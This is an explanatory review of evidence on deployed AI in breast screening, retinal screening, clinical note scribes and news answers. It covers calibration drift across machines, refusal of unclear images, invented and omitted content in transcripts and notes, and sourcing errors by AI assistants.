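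The results include every cancer found within 39 months, including interval cancers and those found at the next screening. By that strict standard, the AI had a sensitivity of 54% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 44% and 95.2% for the first human reader. It flagged a quarter of the women who later had an interval cancer. In a simulation where the AI replaced the second reader, the screening service found about 18% to 20% more cancers and spent a third less time on reading, but 60% more cases needed arbitration.

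The AI flagged 6.3% of the women in one large group, where most of the images came from an older Hologic machine. On the newer model, which the Aberdeen service used, it flagged 10.9%. Two AI systems from different companies therefore flagged too many women on images from the same new model. The women and the clinics also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the machine, but it makes the Aberdeen result harder to dismiss as a defect in one product.

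Kelly and colleagues then connected the system to two London services with 12 screening sites, where it scored 9,266 new cases over the winter of 2023 to 2024. The scores did not affect anyone's care. The researchers had set the thresholds using historical images, aiming to keep the AI's flag rate no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's.

| | Service 1: AI | Service 1: first reader | Service 2: AI | Service 2: first reader |
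|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| After recalibration | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

They noticed the excess after about two weeks and raised the thresholds. The first service then barely met the target, while the second still missed it by more than three points.

As in Aberdeen, the AI could still rank cases, with a per-breast AUROC of 0.98 on both the past and the live images. Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to the eight years between the two datasets, during which the services acquired new machines and the human readers became more cautious about calling women back.

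The researchers used the call-back rate because it was the only figure available in time. Interval cancers would take years to appear, and screening found only 73 cancers in the whole live study. If the AI's sensitivity for such cancers had dropped from 90% to 80%, it would have missed about seven more, spread over two services and several weeks. The weekly figures varied too much for anyone to be confident of seeing that drop.

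### Scores that are too low

Too many flags are at least easy to notice. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite fault in a Swiss screening programme, where the AI scored images from one type of machine too low.

Researchers ran a commercial system, ProFound AI, on 22,673 past mammograms from machines made by Siemens, GE and Philips. The system scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The researchers first chose the best threshold for all the images together, which was 23, and then the best threshold for each machine.

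| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Flagged at the shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Cancers missed that radiologists had found | 2 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 33 |
| Best threshold for this machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Cancers missed that radiologists had found | 4 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 33 |

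With the shared threshold, the system missed more than a third of the cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips images. The London researchers noticed their problem from the number of flags, but a manager who looked only at that number here might have thought the AI worked best on the Philips machine, because its 5.0% flag rate is close to an ordinary call-back rate.

Separate thresholds reduced the total number of flags by almost a third, but the system still missed eight of the 33 cancers on the Philips machine. The threshold was not the only problem there, and Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using an AI system on a particular machine. A company executive told them that its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The researchers suspect this is the cause, but they can't rule out differences in how the machines take or process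 images.

Thirty-three cancers is a small number, and the researchers tested the thresholds on the same images they had used to choose them, which makes the results look better than they should. They also let the AI decide alone, which a real programme wouldn't do. But the company had a licence to sell the system for all three machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists had known that the scores differed. A radiologist who reads images from several machines in one morning might find a score of 16 reassuring each time, even though a 16 from the Philips machine is a reason to look again.

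### Updating the AI

Companies also change the AI itself. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the AI system Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammograms, all from one model of Siemens machine. Transpara scores each mammogram from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer.

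The newer version was better overall. It gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older version, while the share of women who scored 10 rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. But 11 cancers that had scored 10 with the older version scored lower with the newer one, and in three of these both radiologists had found the images clearly suspicious.

The new version did not improve results for interval cancers, where better software would be especially valuable. The old version gave the top score of 10 to 90 of the 200 interval cancers, and the new version gave it to 89. Although the totals were nearly identical, 23 cancers gained the top score and 24 lost it. Larsen and colleagues think there may be a limit to how many interval cancers show any visible sign on the earlier images.

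### The German study

All the studies so far either looked back at old images or withheld the AI's output from the people making decisions. PRAIM, a German study, observed radiologists using AI in their normal work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 463,094 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

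The software, Vara MG, marked about 57% of the mammograms as normal before anyone had read them. It also had a safety net for the 1.5% it rated as most suspicious. A radiologist first read such a case without help, and if she judged it normal, the software showed a warning and pointed to the suspicious area. She could then change her mind or reject the warning. The software gave no result for the remaining images, roughly four in ten.

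With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (plausible range 6% to 31%). They called back 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The safety net led directly to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the images that the software had marked as normal, so they were still checking those images.

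The main weakness is that women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Radiologists chose whether to open each case in the viewer with AI. Some used that viewer to read the images the AI had marked as normal quickly, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the difficult cases in the group without AI. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They gave the most weight to cases that were equally likely to end up in either group, given which radiologists read them and whether the AI had marked them as normal.

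Before adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, and called back 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. Eisemann and colleagues repeated the analysis with several other methods and got similar results, which is good evidence for the higher detection rate. However, the claim that AI did not increase call-backs depends on the adjustment being right.

Over half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never become dangerous. If most of the extra cases are harmless, AI has led to unnecessary operations. It will take several years of follow-up to find out.

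### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden assigned women to two groups at random, which avoided the problem of radiologists choosing their cases. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that the trial included 105,934 women. Half had ordinary double reading. For the other half, Transpara software scored the images first. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist then read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the software's findings.

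An early analysis of the first 80,033 women, which Sánchez reviews, could not yet show a clear increase in detection, but the full trial did. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and a 44% reduction in reading work.

The final results, published in January 2026, add the interval cancers of the following two years. According to RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners, there were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, which is 12% fewer, or roughly 82 women instead of 93. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* points out that this difference was not statistically significant, although several headlines presented it as a proven reduction. The researchers had designed the trial to test whether AI with much less human reading was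 no worse than double reading, and they found that it was no worse.

Sensitivity did rise significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups, as Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening* reports. This seems to conflict with the uncertain result for interval cancers, but the two fit together. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

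$$\frac{6.4}{6.4 + 1.55} \approx 80.5\% \qquad\qquad \frac{5.0}{5.0 + 1.76} \approx 74\%$$

If the interval cancer rate in the AI group had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have been 78%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers. How much this helps women depends on whether the extra cancers found would have caused harm. The evidence is more reassuring here than in Germany, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the interval cancers in the AI group included fewer large and aggressive ones.

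### Why these results can all be true

The AI's ranking was good in both Aberdeen and MASAI. The failure in Aberdeen came from a threshold that the company had brought from elsewhere, so the two results are not simply evidence against and for AI in breast screening. In Germany, the company had set its thresholds on German images before the study began and monitored the output throughout.

Radiologists also had a different role in MASAI. The Aberdeen and Swiss figures are for software that decides alone, whereas in MASAI at least one radiologist read every woman's images. A sudden rise in scores like the one in Aberdeen would have sent more images to a second radiologist. That would have reduced the time saved, but the programme wouldn't have called back half the women it screened.

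A fall in scores would have been more dangerous. Suppose a programme that follows the MASAI rule buys a machine on which cancers tend to score 7 instead of 10. Those images now go to one radiologist, who also sees a fairly low score. The workload falls, which looks like success. Unless someone re-reads a sample of the cleared images, the extra missed cancers appear only as interval cancers over the next two years.

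The German result would not necessarily reveal such a machine, because the 17.6% is an average over machines from five manufacturers.

Finally, each trial tested particular software at a particular time. MASAI used the older of the two Transpara versions that Larsen and colleagues compared. The newer one, available to clinics since December 2024, will probably do at least as well because it scored better in Norway, but this prediction is based on old images. A hospital that buys an AI system because of MASAI has good reason to expect a benefit if the scores on its own machines resemble those in Sweden. It can check this by running the system on its own past images, separately for each machine, and again whenever the machine or the AI gets new software.

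### Systems that refuse an image

The breast screening systems did refuse some images. Google's, for example, did not score images from women with breast implants or sets with missing views. Such checks don't catch a complete set of images that looks different because of new processing. The German software also gave no result when a score fell in the middle of its range. That helps with uncertain cases, but an unfamiliar image can get a wrong score outside the middle range, as the Philips images did.

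Eye screening has made much more use of refusal, where the system declines to judge an image. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness in India, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. To screen for it, a nurse or technician photographs the retina through the pupil. Eye specialists are scarce in many areas, so Google developed a system to grade the photographs. The system first checks whether a photograph is clear enough, and refers the patient to a specialist if it is not.

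Beede and colleagues (2020) studied nurses' early use of the eye-screening system in Thai clinics. The system rejected about a fifth of the images. Many clinics took their photographs in rooms that were not dark enough, so patients' pupils stayed small and the pictures came out dim or blurred. Slow internet connections also delayed the results, because the images had to be sent to a distant server. A patient whose photograph was rejected might have to make an extra trip to a specialist, even if her eyes were healthy.

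Refusing an unclear photograph is safer than guessing, and the nurse knows immediately that something has gone wrong. In Aberdeen, nobody could have seen from a single score that an upgrade had shifted it. But after a refusal, the patient still needs to be screened. If the clinic can darken the room and take another picture, this takes a few minutes. If the patient has to see a specialist hours away instead, they may lose a day's wages, and some won't go.

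### The eye system after launch

The same system later did well in a prospective Thai study from 2022, with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening disease. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists these results.

Their own study examined the system after it had screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The researchers, several of them from Google, drew random samples of images between 2019 and 2023 and had three American eye specialists grade each one. The final sample had 4,537 images, one per patient. For the two most severe stages of the disease, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The system rated four severe cases as moderate, but it refers moderate cases too, so it sent every patient with severe disease to a specialist. About half of its flags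 for severe disease were correct, a high share for a condition that affects fewer than 4% of those screened.

Clinics in India took up to three photographs of each eye, and if none was usable, they gave the patient drops to widen the pupil and tried again. The system still refused 20.9% of the sampled images, while the specialists considered only 13.1% ungradable. Poor photographs therefore explain much of the refusal rate, but the system was also stricter than the specialists. Google deliberately set it that way because a grading system makes fewer mistakes if it handles only the clearest pictures. The system has a separate threshold for refusing images, and a clinic far from any specialist might prefer a more lenient one.

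The system rejected 32.5% of the images from patients over 60, compared with 14.9% of those from younger patients. Brant and colleagues suggest that cloudy lenses and pupils that don't open fully may explain the difference, though they had no pictures of the front of the eye to confirm it.

Refusals also affect how to interpret the accuracy figures, which cover only the images that could be graded. Suppose 40 patients at a clinic have severe disease, 30 with clear photographs and ten with photographs that the system refuses. The system detects 29 of the 30, a sensitivity of 97%. If all ten of the others see a specialist, 39 of the 40 patients get a diagnosis. If only five of the ten go, 34 patients (85%) get one, but the published sensitivity is still 97%. The Indian study counted the patients whom the system referred but did not report how many reached a specialist.

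### When the refusal check fails

A system that refuses bad images has to recognise them, and that check can fail on unfamiliar images just as the scoring can. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes a test in India of a different product, sold by Zeiss. Its developers built it with photographs that experts took in hospitals, using fixed cameras and drops to widen the pupil. In the test, field workers with little training went from house to house with handheld cameras and used no drops.

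The system recognised only 65% of the ungradable images, so a clinic that relied on it to catch bad photographs would have unknowingly accepted the other 35%. It flagged 63% of the eyes that needed a referral, and only about 30% of the eyes it flagged needed one.

*Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a system trained from the start on photographs that field workers had taken with handheld cameras at 20 sites across India. It reached a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 96%. The test used held-back photographs from the same collection, which is easier than external validation, so the system may do worse on another team's photographs. But it did far better than the hospital-trained system under similar conditions, which suggests that the training images mattered more than the price of the camera.

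## Medical notes written by AI

An AI scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the note a doctor would otherwise type. It produces several hundred words about each patient, where screening software gives each image a score, and any of those words may be wrong. Doctors have adopted scribes quickly. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which nearly a third of medical groups had adopted one by early 2024, and puts the number of products at more than 90.

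### From the conversation to the signed record

A phone or computer records the conversation between doctor and patient, and speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript. A language model then selects what belongs in a medical note and arranges it under headings such as history, examination and plan. The doctor reads, edits and signs this draft, which then becomes part of the patient's record.

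When a doctor examines a patient's abdomen without speaking, an AI scribe has nothing to write down. Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that scribes systematically under-record findings that doctors don't say aloud.

Speech recognition software can also transcribe a word wrongly. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language heart clinic where the stomach drug pantoprazole came out as "plantenzorg", which means plant care. Any reader would notice that. But in one of the consultations that Anderson and colleagues tested, an AI scribe replaced a Parkinson's drug with an anticonvulsant, which is harder to notice because it looks normal in a list of medicines.

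If several people are in the room, the software may attribute a statement to the wrong person. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* had found a spouse's transplant recorded in a patient's history. Another draft included a conversation about chemotherapy from when a nurse came in to discuss a different patient.

The language model can also omit information or add it. Anderson and colleagues compared transcripts from four scribes with professional transcriptions and found an average of 13.9 errors per consultation that could have affected the note, though only about a fifth did. The language model probably corrected many of the others from context, as a person would if they saw "plant care" in a list of drugs. But a model that fills gaps with likely words will sometimes fill them wrongly, which puts fabricated information in the note.

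### The Whisper study

Fabrication can also begin in the transcript. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. In April and May 2023, they ran 13,140 short recordings through it twice. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people in the United States, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

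Whisper transcribed most of the speech accurately, but for 187 recordings, or 1.4%, it added words that nobody had said. The additions didn't always recur on the second run, so they appeared in about 1.2% of all transcripts. When one speaker said that Cinderella danced with the prince, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" When another described a call to the fire department, it added a blood-soaked stroller. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the transcripts with added text to be harmful, because the additions were violent, made false claims about people, or imitated a source such as a broadcaster or a website.

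The recordings averaged ten seconds, so a 13-minute consultation is about as long as 80 of them. If 1% of ten-second segments contained invented text, and these errors occurred independently, more than half of consultations of that length would have at least one.

The researchers suspected that pauses caused some of the invented text, because during a pause the model has only background noise to transcribe. Recordings of people with aphasia, who pause more, were 41% silence or very faint sound, compared with 15% for other speakers. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the aphasia recordings and 1.2% of the others. Within each group, though, the recordings with invented text had only slightly more silence than the rest. In a statistical model that adjusted for age, education and other traits, invented text was still linked to silence, but it was also linked to the number of words spoken, so pauses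 explain only part of the problem.

The count of 187 is probably too low, because the researchers looked for passages that differed between the two runs and would have missed any invention that came out the same both times. They also ran the 187 recordings through five other companies' speech recognisers and found no comparable inventions. But they had chosen these recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison is weak evidence of where the other products might fail.

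### Speech recognisers since then

In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings through it again, and only 12 of the transcripts still contained invented text. They found one new case in a random sample of 250 recordings.

Researchers have since used a harder test, audio with no speech, for which the correct transcript is blank. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 86.9% for the same version on their own test set. They cut this to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran, with a small loss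 of accuracy on real speech.

The problem no longer looks specific to OpenAI, though Koenecke and colleagues had thought it was. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), speech recognisers from other makers produced text for 25% to 36% of a set of noise recordings. Whisper is also still widely used, and developers train other recognisers on its transcripts, so its faults may spread, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out.

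None of these percentages is an error rate for medical notes, because a consultation is mostly speech. Someone has to read the notes to find that rate.

### Counting errors in drafts

At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports how the doctors rated 356 of the AI drafts of their own notes. For each error, a doctor estimated, on a scale from 0 to 5, the risk of harm if nobody corrected it.

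| Type of error | Drafts with this error | Rated 4 or 5 for risk |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invention | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real statement misused or given to the wrong speaker | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Omissions were more common than invented details, but invented details were about twice as likely to be serious. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

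About two-thirds of the drafts raised no concerns, while 19 (5.3%) contained an error that a doctor rated 4 or 5. If the sample was typical, the scribe produced about 400 drafts with an error rated that high in two months. The sample may not have been typical, because the doctors had volunteered for the pilot and most rated fewer drafts than the organisers had asked for.

In a stricter test, Anderson and colleagues played recordings of 14 simulated consultations to five AI scribes and checked each draft note against a list of items it should contain. On average, 26.3% of the items were missing or wrong. The share was 17% to 23% for the four commercial products and 46% for the free one. The drafts contained an average of three errors per consultation that could have caused moderate or severe harm.

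The worst error concerned a simulated patient with pneumonia and sepsis. The doctor said the patient needed immediate admission and named the antibiotic and dose. In the free product's draft, the doctor would consider admission and would start antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection.

Error counts depend heavily on what reviewers look for, so totals from different studies are not comparable. Anderson and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of two AI scribes that found 2.88 errors per note. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three scribes already in use, lists 618 findings in 17 categories and separately estimates how many distinct errors they represent.

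In a Veterans Health Administration study described by UW Medicine (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five staged visits. Six raters scored the notes without knowing whether a clinician or an AI had written them, according to NEJM Clinician. For a visit about chest pain, the clinicians' notes averaged 42.2 points and the AI notes 34.8. The AI notes scored lower on all ten qualities measured, with one of the largest gaps in thoroughness, epocrates reports. But the clinicians did not have other patients waiting, as they would on a working day, so their notes may have been better than usual.

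### Ontario's purchasing test

Health authorities can test scribes before doctors buy them. Ontario's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, did so and approved 20 vendors. It sent all of them the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the notes that came back. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) gives the results for the approved products:

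- 9 of the 20 invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a finding of "no masses".
- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording, and 6 did so in both.

The agency approved them anyway because accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points in that stage of the evaluation. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a vendor could have received zero for it and still qualified.

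The test used only two recordings, so it can't show how often a product makes such errors. The results may also make the products look better than they are, because the vendors produced their notes out of the evaluators' sight. They declared the notes unedited, but they could have processed a recording several times and sent the best result. Supply Ontario accepted four of the auditor's five recommendations to it and part of the fifth.

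Some Canadian doctors replied in a JMIR article that AI scribes are accurate when a physician reviews the notes. The physician's review is therefore the main safeguard.

### Why omissions are hard to catch

Omissions made up 45% of the errors that the Davis doctors reported and 76% of those that Anderson and colleagues counted. The products, definitions and methods of checking all differed. Anderson's team had a list, while the Davis doctors relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and may well have missed some omissions because nothing reminded them of what had been left out.

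Omissions are harder for a doctor to catch than invented sentences, because she has to remember the missing detail with nothing on the page to prompt her. In one of the simulated visits, a pregnant patient mentioned an aspirin allergy, and two of the five scribes left it out of their drafts. The next doctor may be unable to tell those notes from the notes of a patient with no allergy.

*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* tested six scribes for primary care, and all six left things out of their notes. Choosing a better product may reduce omissions without ending them. A doctor could find every omission by replaying the recording, but this would take as long as the visit.

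### What a signature shows

Automation bias makes it harder to review a fluent draft. In a trial reported by NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors could consult ChatGPT about invented cases. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than the others, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

At Davis, doctors left 14.9% of the drafts unedited. This doesn't prove carelessness, because a far larger share of the rated drafts raised no concerns. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. Personal style and specialty explain some of this variation, but doctors can still put very different amounts of work into the notes they sign.

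A doctor's own work on the note seems to help. *For the record*, a 2026 review, reports that approval rates were highest for notes that clinicians drafted together with AI. Errors can still remain in signed notes. Anderson and colleagues cite research that found them in 4.8% to 71% of signed notes made with dictation software. However, *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns against applying results from older speech recognition directly to today's AI scribes. A misheard word often makes a sentence look odd, while language models tend to write sentences that read well.

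The most direct test would compare AI drafts with the notes doctors signed and count the errors that remained. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found limited work of this kind. An outside specialist points out in an article in The Hospitalist that the veterans study didn't examine edited notes.

Ontario's auditor also noted that the software did not require doctors to confirm they had checked a note, and recommended adding this requirement. A confirmation button would record who accepted the note, but a hurried doctor could click it without reading the note.

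### Errors that later readers inherit

Suppose a doctor reviewing an AI-drafted note misses a false statement that the patient has diabetes. A specialist reads the note and repeats the diagnosis in her own letter. A third doctor then finds it in two doctors' documents, which looks like confirmation, although both came from the same faulty draft. If someone adds diabetes to the patient's list of conditions, software that calculates risks from the record may use it too.

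Other language models may also read the note. Hospitals have begun to use AI to draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that doctors used the AI's text in 57% of 384 discharges. If an AI-written note contains a false diagnosis, the model drafting the summary can repeat it in new words, which makes the source of the error harder to trace.

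An interpreter's mistakes can carry over into the AI-written notes of the same visit. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on staged consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe's notes repeated 11 of them and the other's repeated 12. The scribes repeated mistakes in translating the patient's words (8 and 10 out of 10) far more often than mistakes in translating the doctor's (3 and 2 out of 10). The sample is small, but the pattern is worrying because a doctor who can't understand the patient directly can't easily correct the draft.

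Errors may also spread from one note to the next. KevinMD's *The hidden risks of AI documentation tools in clinical practice* (2026) argues that a wrong diagnosis can follow a patient for years. It describes a patient who found information in her record that her doctor had neither added deliberately nor noticed. The argument is plausible, but the article doesn't measure how often this happens. Neither the Davis pilot nor the simulation by Anderson and colleagues tracked whether errors carried over into later notes.

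### What doctors gain

Doctors spend a great deal of time typing, often in the evening, and scribes are meant to reduce it. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 doctors to use one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to work as usual. Over two months, Nabla reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with usual practice (plausible range 2% to 17%). DAX made no significant difference. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* puts the savings at 23 seconds per note for Nabla and 5 for DAX. Doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so the saving per recorded visit may have been larger.

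In a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, the 1,809 who adopted an AI scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*. The 32% of adopters who used it in more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. The study did not assign scribes at random, so the heaviest users may be the clinicians whose visits suit a scribe best.

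Burnout also seems to fall. Both groups with scribes in the Los Angeles trial reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that burnout scores fell in another randomised trial, in which 66 clinicians started using a scribe in three waves. The most striking figure comes from *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, where the share of burnt-out clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days, but that study had no control group.

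These results are self-reported by people who knew whether they had an AI scribe, and expecting a benefit can improve such answers for a while. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review of 13 scribe studies, rates the evidence as limited and finds that another clinic might see no effect on burnout. Still, several studies report improvement, and typing less may matter to a tired doctor even if it saves little time.

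The harm to patients is much less certain. In the Los Angeles trial, doctors said they "occasionally" saw clinically significant inaccuracies, and they reported one mild adverse event in about 15,000 recorded visits. That is reassuring about immediate harm, but an adverse event is reported only if someone notices it and connects it to the note. An error such as a missing allergy also might not cause harm within the two months studied.

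Time spent checking the notes also reduces the time that AI saves. The drafts in Anderson's study averaged 444 words, which takes about two minutes to read properly. Nabla saved an average of 23 seconds per note in the trial, so a doctor who spends 23 seconds longer checking each note loses that saving.

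## News and health answers from AI assistants and search engines

Someone who asks an AI assistant about a war or a blood test usually has nothing to compare the answer with, unlike a doctor checking an AI-written note about a visit she remembers. They can open any pages it cites, but that takes time they were hoping to save. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of respondents used AI chatbots for news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Many more people see AI answers without asking for them, because Google now puts them at the top of its search results.

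### From question to answer

A language model on its own has no information about events after its training ends. Companies therefore combine the model with a web search to answer questions about the news, and any step in this process can go wrong. Software finds web pages that match the question, selects passages and gives them to the model, which writes an answer. The product then adds links to the pages as sources.

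An AI assistant's search may find the wrong page. ChatEurope (2026), a chatbot from a group of European media organisations, searches only articles that editors have chosen. Even so, its team found that vague questions were more likely to bring up articles from the wrong period. A search of the open web can also return very old pages and satire. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, gives an example of each. When the BBC asked Microsoft's Copilot whether to worry about bird flu, the answer mentioned a vaccine trial under way in Oxford, citing an article from 2006. When Radio France asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk had done a Nazi salute, the answer quoted a satirical radio segment as evidence.

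People can also publish false information that AI answers then repeat. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship he had made up. A day later, Google's AI answer also ranked him first and cited the championship, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald.

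When software selects a passage from a page, it can leave out a condition that matters. Suppose a page says that adults can take a painkiller every four hours, and the next sentence excludes people with kidney disease. If the software selects only the first sentence, a patient with kidney disease gets advice that doesn't apply to her. The software can also leave out who is speaking. In an answer to Czech Radio, Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. Its source was an interview in which a politician gave this as his opinion.

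The model can also misreport a passage that is correct and complete. In an answer to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, Gemini listed "fentanyl-related items" among the goods on which Donald Trump had imposed tariffs. According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. Models can also leave out information. ChatEurope's team started with the fastest model but switched to a slower one because the first model's answers lacked details from the articles.

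Finally, the link may not support the claim beside it. Perplexity, another assistant, wrote in an answer to the German broadcaster ARD that ARD's news programme had described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the cited page contains no such description. Some links in other answers led to pages that had never existed. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations" because they make an answer look researched without supporting it.

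### Apple's news summaries

Apple's summaries of news notifications used a language model to condense headlines that news apps had already sent to the iPhone. This involved no search, so any false statement that wasn't in the headlines came from the summarizing step.

In December 2024, Apple's AI notification summaries turned a BBC headline into "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of killing the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. Willison (2024) also describes a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, which became "Netanyahu arrested". The summary left out the warrant and so reported a possible arrest as one that had happened. Willison understood that a fairly small model running on the phone wrote the summaries.

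Other alerts under the BBC's logo wrongly announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts final, which had not yet been played, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025). The logo gave readers good reason to think the BBC had made the mistakes.

The BBC complained in December, and Apple promised in January to make it clearer when its AI had written the text, as Computing's *Apple shelves misleading AI news alert feature* reports. Critics thought this was not enough, and later that month Apple switched the feature off for all news and entertainment apps. It kept the summaries for other apps and put them in italics. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* quotes Reporters Without Borders, which wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate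 headline, something no developer of a language model can promise at present.

In July 2025, AppleInsider reported that a test version of iOS 26, the next iPhone software, offered news summaries again, now with a red warning that they might change the meaning of a headline and that users should verify the information. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reports that testers found the problem only partly solved. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports that the final version kept the feature. The warning is accurate, but users who follow it have to read the original headlines, so the summaries save them no time.

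The public evidence against the feature consisted of mistakes that journalists and readers had noticed. Nobody had counted the correct summaries, so the error rate is unknown and could be one in a hundred or one in a million. Apple could decide what to do about the feature without knowing the rate, because a false report that a named man has shot himself is serious even if such errors are rare.

### How journalists graded four assistants

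In a study by the EBU and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages, between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", came from audience searches and were not chosen to be difficult.

At the broadcasters, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions to a broadcaster's reporting. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An accuracy issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

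Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 81% had at least a minor one. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

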